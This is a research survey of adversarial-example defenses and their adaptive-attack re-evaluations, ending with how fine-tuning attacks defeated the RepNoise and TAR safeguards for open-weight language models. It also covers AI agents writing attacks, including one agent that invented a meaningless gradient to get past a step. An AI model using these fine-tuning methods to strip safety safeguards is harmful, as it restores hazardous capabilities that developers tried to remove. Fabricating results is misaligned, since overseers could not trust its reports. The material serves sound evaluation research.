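Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, wanted to make networks respond less linearly to their inputs, because some researchers blamed this linearity for adversarial examples. Their defense represents each color value by a row of digits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each digit is 1 if the color value is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. Both 0.64 and 0.66 become 1111110000.

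Since the digits jump from 0 to 1, ordinary gradient attacks cannot reach the color values behind them, so Buckman and colleagues designed a many-step attack that searches over the digits. They used it to test the defense and, with seven steps, for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with color values changing by at most 0.031, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under this attack. Adversarial training raised that to about 80% (79.16% in the abstract, against a previous best of 50.00%).

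One of the developers' own results did not fit this account. When they attacked the adversarially trained network with images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained one, accuracy was 67%, so an attacker without access to the network did 13 points more damage than one with full access. Bender and colleagues treat high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy as a sign of masking mixed with some real robustness, and this turned out to be such a case.

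For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the *k*-th digit with

min(max(*x* − *k*/*l*, 0), 1)

where *x* is the color value and *l* is the number of levels. This stand-in rises steadily after the threshold, whereas the real digit jumps. For a value of 0.66 and ten levels, the first six digits become 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the last four are 0. The slope is 1 for the first six and 0 for the rest, so the attacker adds up the slopes of the loss for the first six digits to decide whether to brighten or darken the pixel. This is a crude guide. If the pixel gets brighter, the next digit to change is the seventh, which contributes nothing to the sum. Over many steps it was still good enough.

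Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. Even with half the permitted change, accuracy was 1%, no better than an ordinary network's. With adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy under the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. The encoding therefore reduced robustness by about 20 points, although it had appeared to add 30.

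Athalye and colleagues attribute the loss to the training. The developers had trained the network against their own, comparatively weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one. The 67% result revealed the masking but not its severity. Anyone who took it as the corrected figure would have overestimated the network's accuracy under the adaptive attack by more than a factor of two.

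### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposes a defense that applies two random steps to an image before passing it to an existing network. The first step resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random width and equal height from 299 to 330 pixels. The second pads the result with black pixels to 331 by 331, placing the resized image at a random position. An image resized to *r* pixels has 332 − *r* possible positions in each direction, so summing (332 − *r*)² over all the sizes gives 12,528 combinations of size and position.

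Xie and colleagues tested images that the networks had classified correctly without the defense. On unaltered images, the randomization lowered Inception v3's accuracy only from 100% to 97.3%. A strong many-step attack that did not account for the randomization reduced accuracy to 0% without the defense and to 96.9% with it. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense ranked second in a 2017 competition with 107 teams.

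The developers also considered attackers who knew about the random steps. In their strongest test, the attacker looked for a change that worked on a small, fixed set of patterns at once, which reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8%. They did not try to attack all 12,528 patterns together, writing that this was "computationally impossible" and might not converge.

An attacker can avoid going through all the patterns by using expectation over transformation, which draws a random sample of them at every step and averages the gradients. The altered picture then cannot become specialized to one fixed set, as it had in the developers' test. With changes of at most 0.031, this reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues also made the task harder by choosing a wrong label at random for each picture and counting a success only if the defense misclassified the picture ten times out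 of ten. The attack still produced the chosen label every time.

Xie and colleagues were probably right that checking every pattern would take too long, but they wrongly assumed that any attack would take as long as an exhaustive one.

### Defense-GAN and the partial break

Defense-GAN uses an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture that resembles its training data. To classify a handwritten digit, the defense searches for the code whose picture is closest to that digit and classifies the generated picture instead. This is meant to remove an attacker's small alterations, because a generator trained on digits should be unable to reproduce them.

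Its developers attacked it by computing gradients through the whole search. Even with no limit on how much they could change the picture, they fooled the most vulnerable version only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An attacker with no limit can replace a 3 with a 7, so success rates this low showed that the attack was not working.

To attack Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues changed variables and searched over the latent codes. For every digit they tried, they found a generated picture that was close to the original and that the classifier got wrong. The average change was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for fooling the undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return each of these pictures unchanged, and the classifier would still get it wrong. The real defense searches imperfectly and tends to return a slightly different picture, which often undid the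 attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore fell back on the backward-pass technique, which left accuracy at 55%.

A July 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes a stronger attack on Defense-GAN. It also searches over latent codes, but it averages over small random disturbances to the generated picture, which favors pictures that still fool the classifier after being changed slightly. The attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 3% with the same permitted change as before, and to 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's developers had recommended. The 55% measured under the earlier, competent adaptive attack was therefore no better as a measure of robustness than the developers' original 96%.

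### The two defenses that survived

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the other two defenses. For multi-step adversarial training, they measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. Na and colleagues' cascade adversarial training trains a network on single-step attacks and on images produced by multi-step attacks on another network. For this defense, Athalye and colleagues measured 15% accuracy.

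A defense survived if its claim was accurate, even if it was not very robust. Na and colleagues had claimed only about 16% accuracy, because they had correctly run a strong attack on their own network. Multi-step adversarial training reached more than 70% under the same limit on input changes. The thermometer network, whose claim proved inaccurate, kept 30% accuracy under changes twice as large.

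Athalye and colleagues give two reasons for believing that multi-step adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients. First, gradient attacks fooled the network on a good share of the pictures but did not push accuracy below the claimed level. Second, Mądry and colleagues had run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend, and the results came out in the expected order. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under a 7-step attack and lower still under the 20-step attack. Athalye and colleagues also caution that adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet and that training on one type of change gave only limited protection against others.

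Later results support the judgment. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024, from a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. Under attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), the models' average accuracy was 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, still below the 79.16% that Buckman and colleagues claimed in 2018.

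These robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Still, resistance to attack is sometimes real, and years of stronger attacks have not eliminated it in these models. The precedent is a reason to test further when a search fails, but not to assume that every failure is due to masking.

### Five warning signs

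Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. In each, an attack does worse than it should, given what the attacker knows or is allowed to do.

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. The many-step attack can keep improving the picture after its first step, so it should do better. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss.
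2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some pictures. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the picture entirely. Mądry and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with changes of up to 0.7. Any limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform gray.
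4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Trying 100,000 or more random changes makes no use of the model's gradients, so a working gradient attack should not lose to it.
5. A larger limit does not raise the success rate. Every change that the smaller limit permits is also available under the larger one.

A tester can use these comparisons without knowing how a defense works. The developers' own results showed the second sign for thermometer encoding and the third for Defense-GAN.

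The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality also showed the third sign. It computes a score from a picture's distances to its nearest neighbors inside the network. Its developers, Ma and colleagues, tried an attack that aimed to both fool the classifier and lower this score. The attack never succeeded, even with no limit on how much it could change the picture. Athalye and colleagues found that the gradient was misleading because it depended on the picture's current neighbors, which change as the picture changes.

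They defeated the detector without that gradient by attacking only the classifier until it was very confident in the wrong label. The detector passed 97% of the resulting pictures as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified ones.

### A defense that passed all five checks

Other researchers began to use the five signs as a test that a defense could pass. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, tests for several of them as "sanity checks" to show that its method does not rely on gradient obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case.

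*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that the five signs of obfuscated gradients do not cover. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network, for instance to its weights, and learns during adversarial training how strong the noise should be. According to the paper that introduced it, the method shows none of the five signs.

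Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet. With changes of up to 4/255, the network without noise had 50.94% accuracy under a 10-step attack. Adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.60%. They then repeated the attack, averaging the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step. The noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so it was less robust than the network without noise.

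The same pattern held in all 16 combinations of network, type of noise and permitted change that Popovic and colleagues tested. Compared with the network without noise, the noisy network was more accurate under the ordinary 10-step attack and less accurate under the averaged one. In 7 of the 16, the noisy network still looked better when the averaged attack took only one step, so a tester had to take many steps as well as correct for the noise.

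The five signs probably failed to reveal the masking because they all compare attacks with one another. Noise can weaken both single-step and many-step attacks while leaving the many-step attack stronger. A larger perturbation limit still helps the attacker, and an unlimited attack still succeeds. The results then follow the expected order, although the accuracy figures are too high. Comparing the network with the same network without noise, under an attack suited to randomness, exposed the problem.

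Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checks, but warn that even this may miss some cases. Any of the five signs of masking is therefore a good reason to doubt a defense, but the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that the defense works.

The same weakness still turns up in new defenses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a method that combines a network's internal activity at several noisy resolutions, and found that the randomness and the way of combining the results caused severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive attacks reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. An earlier version of the report gave incorrect results because a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit.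 Claims to have broken a defense therefore need checking too, though a successful attack is easier to check than a failed one, since anyone can measure how much the picture changed and see which label the model gives it.

### Rules for adaptive attacks and computing limits

Developers who change a defense after an adaptive attack have to design a new attack for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a model's final evaluation on test data, which comes after all design decisions.

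They also recommend running many attacks and counting a picture as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under every attack. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both fools the network on every picture, so its accuracy should be reported as 0%.

Athalye and colleagues give fewer than several thousand steps as an example of an artificially low attack budget. They used between 100 and 10,000 steps for most of their own attacks. Their search over Defense-GAN's latent codes used 50,000 steps per image and took less than a minute.

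A defense can legitimately assume some limits on an attacker's computing. Cryptographers routinely assume that an attacker cannot complete certain very long computations, and Mądry and colleagues refer to this tradition when they propose to defend against attackers who use only gradients. But cryptographers set the limit far beyond what a real attacker could carry out, while a limit of a few hundred steps reflects what the developers chose to run.

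A threat model can also keep some things secret from the attacker, but Athalye and colleagues think the attacker should always know the network's design and training method and be able to submit images and see the results. When they tested randomized defenses, the attacker knew how the defense made its random choices but not what they would be. They ask developers to make testable claims, such as 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker who may change each color value by at most 0.031.

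Several developers had tested their defenses with adaptive attacks, which take the defense into account. Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for their encoding, Xie and colleagues attacked several random patterns at once, Ma and colleagues included the detector's score in their attack, and Defense-GAN's developers computed gradients through the defense's own search. All four attacks failed or fell short because of a problem in how they searched for adversarial examples, which a different method could avoid.

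## Thirteen defenses from 2018 to 2020 whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

By early 2020, nearly all developers tried to break their own defenses with adaptive attacks before publishing them, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Almost none had done so in 2017, and about a third had in the ICLR 2018 study. Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defenses to find out whether better testing had produced more robust models, and they broke all thirteen.

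Three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted the papers. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, taking only one where several shared an idea, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the field. But they published results for every defense they had initially selected, so they did not leave out any that held up. Twelve of the defenses protect image classifiers and one detects altered speech recordings.

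The developers of three of the thirteen defenses had not tested adaptive attacks, so at most ten had. The new attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the developers' own. Most of the defenses added no robustness. The developers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

The table shows six of the defenses on CIFAR-10. Attacks could change each color value by up to about 0.031, except against ensemble diversity, where the limit was 0.01.

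| Defense | What it does | Problem with the original attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | Followed slopes that held only very close to the picture | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | Computed unstable gradients | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong guesses | Took too few steps, and too short ones | 48.4% | 0% |
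| Mixup inference | Blends the picture with other pictures | Averaged the results of failed attacks instead of averaging gradients | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the picture | Did not average over the random choices | About 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector per class | Pursued the wrong goal | 55% | 37% |

Some of the networks in the table had also received adversarial training, which explains part of their remaining accuracy. The network used with mixup inference, for example, had 42.5% accuracy without the blending, so the defense added almost nothing.

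### Ensemble diversity: an attack that stopped after ten steps

Ensemble diversity, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2019, averages the probabilities from several networks. Training rewards the networks for agreeing on the correct class but dividing the remaining probability differently among the wrong ones. If one network ranks "bird" second for an image of an airplane and another ranks "truck" second, a change that pushes the first network toward "bird" should have less effect on the second network.

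The developers ran many attacks on the ensemble, but three of them were nearly identical. Each of those three took ten steps of a tenth of the permitted change, so a pixel that started at its original value could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. The ensemble's reported accuracy was also a hint that the attacks were weak. With changes of up to 0.02, it was 30.4%, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues considered such an advantage unlikely.

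They started from the developers' own code and strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Developers' attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Several attempts with the different attack | 0% |

The second attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves toward the original while keeping the wrong label. The first attack started near the original and moved outward.

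Longer steps alone removed 22 of the 48 points. Step length corresponds to the learning rate in fine-tuning. Going beyond 250 steps did not lower accuracy further, so a tester who stopped there would have had good reason to think the attack had converged, and would have reported 10% accuracy for an ensemble that the attackers later reduced to 0%.

### One detector per class: an attack with the wrong goal

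Yin and colleagues tested their defense, asymmetrical adversarial training (2020), much more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold, and write that Yin's team "seemed to have done everything right".

The defense trains one detector for each class. The cat detector, for example, learns to give high scores to cats and low scores to everything else, including pictures of other things that an attacker has altered to raise its score. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, then the detector for that label accepts or rejects the picture. An attacker has to fool both the classifier and that one detector.

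The developers' adaptive attack changes the picture until the classifier gets it wrong, then raises the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. If the classifier now labels an airplane as a cat, only the cat detector matters. But if the truck detector has the highest score, the attack raises that score and wastes the permitted change. A better search would not fix this, because the cat detector may still reject the picture with the highest possible truck score. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent because a higher loss does not always mean a stronger attack.

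Their own attack chooses one wrong class, pushes the classifier toward it, and then raises only that class's detector score. It repeats this for each of the nine wrong classes, taking 100 steps for each, and keeps the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered pictures, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defense has no separate classifier and picks the class with the highest detector score. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary multi-step adversarial training achieves.

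Doubling the number of steps and trying ten starting points lowered accuracy by only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues think further attacks are unlikely to lower it much more, partly because nothing about the defense suggests gradient masking. The developers had overestimated the defense's robustness even though its gradients were usable.

### Complicated attacks

Hu and colleagues' detector (2019) checks that random noise doesn't change a picture's label and that an attack can change it in a few steps. Adversarial examples usually fail one of these checks, because those near the decision boundary change label under noise and those far from it take too many steps to change.

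The developers attacked their detector with a sum of four loss terms, one to fool the classifier and three to pass the checks. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term would outweigh the others, because the developers had not weighted each term separately. The length of each attack step also depended on the size of the gradient, which could be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier was confident.

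The replacement attack makes an adversarial example that the classifier is very confident about, then blends it with the original picture and searches for a mixture that passes both checks. This method doesn't need a combined loss. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the pictures.

Comparing an adaptive attack with a standard one can show that the adaptive attack is poor. Attackers who know about a defense can still use any attack that ignores it, so their best attack should do at least as well. ME-Net's developers designed two adaptive attacks, and both did much worse than a standard attack they had also tried. This showed that the adaptive attacks were badly designed, so their weak results were not evidence that ME-Net was robust.

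A developer's failure to break their own defense is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was sound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them. TAR's developers also attacked their own defense, which raises the same question of whether the attacks were sound.

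### Checking that the attack works

Carlini and colleagues offer a checklist for finding such errors. It includes most of the five warning signs of gradient masking and adds several checks on the attack.

One check is to double the number of attack steps. If the longer attack fools more pictures, the shorter one stopped too early and the reported accuracy is too high. The tester keeps adding steps until the result stops changing. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic threat models allow an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, although Carlini and colleagues cite a case in another setting that needed a million. The ten-step attack on ensemble diversity would have failed this check at once.

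Passing this test proves less than failing it, as the same ensemble showed at 250 steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, partly explain why. When every step has the same length, the loss tends to level off early, often below what an attack with better-chosen steps can reach, so more steps of that length make little difference. Carlini and colleagues also recommend varying the step length and starting from several random points.

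Other checks use cases where the attack should succeed. A tester can remove the defense and attack the plain network, or hold a randomized defense's choices constant. If the attack still fails, the fault is probably in the attack. Carlini and colleagues also advise trying any new attack on models known to be weak. A relearning test could use a similar control, by checking that its fine-tuning settings bring back a behavior known to be only suppressed.

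Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defenses to pass every check, and note that multi-step adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, fails at least one.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune anything. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that begin with long steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients.

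One of the gradient attacks uses a loss that avoids the scaling problem behind defensive distillation:

−(*z*_y − max *z*_i) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎)

Here *z*_y is the logit of the correct class, the maximum is over the other classes, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the three largest logits are 10, 4 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −6/9. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives the same loss, −600/900. One CIFAR-10 network had logits so large that almost all its gradients were zero. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack with the usual loss and 44.50% with this one.

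Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of that from the developers' own attack, which took much more computation. Several defenses that had supposedly set new records were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, which had 44.04% accuracy. Most of the strongest models used some form of adversarial training.

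AutoAttack gave the field a common minimum test, and Croce and Hein claimed no more for it. It does not apply directly to defenses that detect and reject images, such as those of Yin and Hu. It had been run on four of the thirteen defenses, and it only partly broke two of them that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

k-Winners-Take-All was deliberately designed to make its gradients useless to attackers. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, so a tiny change to the picture can alter which ones it keeps and make the loss jump. AutoAttack reduced accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44% on its own, while the best of the gradient attacks reduced it only to 32.34%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the picture at each step, which reduced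 accuracy to 0.16%.

AutoAttack is sometimes stronger than a hand-built attack, however. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of ME-Net to 26.3%, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 32%. The two teams may have tested different trained copies of each network, so the comparisons are rough.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks can be enough, because for any attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, allows for this. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy from any attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying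 on existing attack implementations without validating them.

### AI agents as attackers

Developers have continued to overestimate their defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers broke twelve defenses for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For image classifiers, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to larger models.

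Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. AI agents may change this, since they can read a defense's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested agents on 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defense's accuracy to less than half of what it was on unaltered pictures.

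The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code, got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a suitable form and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked as an attack on 13, and a many-step attack succeeded on 11. In one failed case, the agent made up a gradient for a step that had no derivative, basing it on the sum of the pixels, which made it nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. When obfuscated gradients made a many-step attack fail, the agent never found the right fix.

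A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses and 79% of the simplified ones. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Newer models would probably do better, and agents that can write a new attack for each defense would make adaptive testing much less work. Still, a better attack might break most of the research defenses that these agents failed to break.

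## RepNoise and TAR: two fine-tuning defenses and their re-evaluation

In 2024, two groups published RepNoise and TAR, training methods meant to keep open-weight language models safe even after others fine-tuned them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and block users. Once anyone can download the weights, it can do neither, so any safeguard has to be in the weights. A few steps of fine-tuning usually undo ordinary refusal training.

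RepNoise's developers said that it removes harmful information from the model. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, December 2024; ICLR 2025) reported new tests of both released models. The team included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break many of the image defenses. Both safeguards failed after small changes to the original tests, and in both models the supposedly unlearned abilities came back after fine-tuning on other data.

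### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities in a model and merely routes around them. (Domenic Rosati also led the later experiment that rescaled attention weights.) They wanted to take the information out instead, so that an attacker would have to teach it again. Their training loss has three parts:

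*L* = *L*(harmless) + *α* · *L*(noise) − *β* · *L*(harmful)

The first part is the usual loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The middle part measures how far the model's representations of harmful text, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for it, are from random noise, and training reduces that distance. The last part is the loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises this loss and makes those answers less probable. The constants *α* and *β* set how much each part counts.

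If the representations were pure noise regardless of the harmful text, later layers would have nothing to build an answer from. Rosati and colleagues define removal as a drop in the mutual information between the representations and the harmful output, where mutual information measures how much can be learned about one from the other. They apply the noise and harmful-answer terms at every layer.

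RepNoise was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three learning rates. A separate classifier scored the model's answers to harmful questions for harmfulness, from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.05 before the attacks and 0.47 to 0.74 after them. With RepNoise, it scored 0.08 to 0.13 after the attacks. Qi and colleagues describe this result as the model still refusing over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

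The noise term was essential. Without it, the defended model scored 0.26 after the weakest attack and 0.77 after the strongest. RepNoise gave no protection when the developers froze roughly the first ten layers during training. RepNoise models learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as the undefended model did, so the method had not simply made the weights hard to train.

### Signs of obstruction in the original RepNoise results

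As evidence of removal, Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful questions from a model's internal activity. The probes were significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the undefended one, and fine-tuning on harmful data did not restore their accuracy. But recognizing a harmful question differs from answering it. Fine-tuning made the undefended model far more harmful without improving the probes' accuracy on it, so that accuracy did not measure what the attack changed.

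As a control, the developers also fine-tuned a network with random weights. After 10,000 harmful examples, it scored between 0.82 and 0.86, while the RepNoise model scored 0.12 or 0.13. A model that had only lost its harmful knowledge should learn from those examples at least as well as a network that starts from nothing. The RepNoise model's much lower score suggests that something in its weights was obstructing the fine-tuning.

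Rosati and colleagues did not consider the random network a useful control, because it merely mimics the harmful text it has seen. That is a fair reason not to treat its score as real ability, but the RepNoise model could also have scored high by mimicry, and it did not. Its earlier refusal training does not explain the difference, since the undefended model had the same training and scored about 0.74.

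The developers reported other weaknesses. A higher learning rate with 10,000 examples raised the harmfulness score to 0.74, as did an attack with only 100 examples from a different collection of harmful questions. The same attack with questions from the original collection left the score at 0.06. Results depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. With one seed the defense held for three passes through the attack data, but with another it failed after a single pass at the same learning rate. The developers gave this sensitivity as their reason for not reporting averages over seeds, and they used the same seed for all their main results.

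### TAR

TAR stands for Tampering Attack Resistance. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it mainly to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to restrict knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

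The method has two stages. The first, random mapping, pushes the model's representations of restricted text toward random vectors, much as RepNoise does. The second trains the weights *θ* to withstand fine-tuning:

min over *θ* of [ *λ*₁ · average over attacks of *L*(resist) at attack(*θ*) + *λ*₂ · *L*(retain) at *θ* ]

Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. The first loss is low if the restriction still holds at those weights, and the second is low if the original weights still work well on permitted text. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ balance the two losses.

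Each round of the second stage starts with an inner loop, in which a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current weights for 64 steps. At several points during the attack, the developers measure how uncertain the attacked model is about held-out restricted text. They compute which change to the attacked weights would make the model more uncertain, and apply that change to the weights from before the attack. They also add an update that protects permitted knowledge. Training runs for 750 rounds and, in the biology case, draws on six simulated attacks.

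Applying the change to the earlier weights is an approximation. An exact calculation would also have to account for how altering the starting weights affects the attacker's entire fine-tuning run, which would take too much computation for a model of this size.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished model in up to 28 ways, varying the data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Some of the attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. In the first release, average accuracy on the biology questions was 24.0% before the attacks and 31.3% after. Models defended with four other methods ended between 57% and 60%, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. On permitted subjects, TAR lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 54.9%.

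The developers reported that TAR failed against two attacks that used LoRA. This common, low-compute form of fine-tuning trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

### Resistance in a model that still had the knowledge

In an ablation in the later version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues trained some models with only one of TAR's two stages. The results distinguish resistance from removal more clearly than any of the attacks do. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions.

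| Training | Before attacks | Average after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random mapping only | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The model that skipped random mapping answered 47.3% of the questions correctly, far above chance, so it still had much of the knowledge. Yet it resisted fine-tuning as well as the full version did. Attacks meant to restore its knowledge instead lowered its accuracy by almost 12 points on average, to 35.5%. A tester who looked only at that second score could have wrongly concluded that little was left to recover.

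The attacks probably lowered accuracy by damaging the whole model. TAR's developers note that when it keeps accuracy on restricted questions low after an attack, accuracy on permitted subjects is low too. For about 200 steps of one attack, the model gave nearly equal probability to every word fragment in its vocabulary when predicting restricted text. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the damage acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. That is reasonable for a safeguard, but fine-tuning a model that had lost only its restricted knowledge should not damage its other knowledge.

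### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The abstract of the TAR paper's first version said that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". A later version says hundreds of steps. Between the two versions, Tamirisa and colleagues found two faults, which they describe in an appendix.

One problem was that the training text meant to preserve the model's general abilities contained much of the material the model was supposed to forget. This left a weakness that anyone could exploit by rephrasing a prompt, without fine-tuning. The developers cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method and settings.

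The other fault affected the tests. Fine-tuning shuffles its examples, but a software library had been replacing the developers' random seeds with a default one, so every order used in testing had also occurred in training. The test attacks therefore resembled the model's training more closely than intended. This is somewhat like training an image classifier on a single-step attack and then testing it with the same attack, which it passes.

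After the fault was corrected, resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the examples, but at 500 steps it was consistent for nearly all attacks. The new tests therefore stop at 500 steps and average three runs per attack. The biology tests use 26 attacks instead of 28. Average accuracy after the attacks was 35.2%, compared with 31.3% in the first release, even though the attacks were shorter.

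### Repeating the original attacks

Qi and colleagues tested the weights that both teams had released and consulted the developers about the tests. They stayed within each defense's threat model, which covered only fine-tuning attacks. For TAR, they tested the biology version and, at the developers' request, used the corrected model for most experiments.

RepNoise's original test code turned shuffling off and always chose the model's most probable next word, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues began by turning shuffling on and running each of the original attacks five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but at the two higher learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

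The re-evaluation of TAR repeated three attacks from the original paper, five times each. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60% accuracy.

| Defense and measure | Before attack | After attack, as first reported | After attack, best of five runs | Undefended model |
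|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, harmfulness from 0 to 1, two higher learning rates | 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.13 | Almost the same as undefended | 0.72 to 0.74 after the same attacks |
| TAR, accuracy on biology questions, three attacks | About 28% | Near chance for two, about 45% for one | Over 60% for all three | About 71% |

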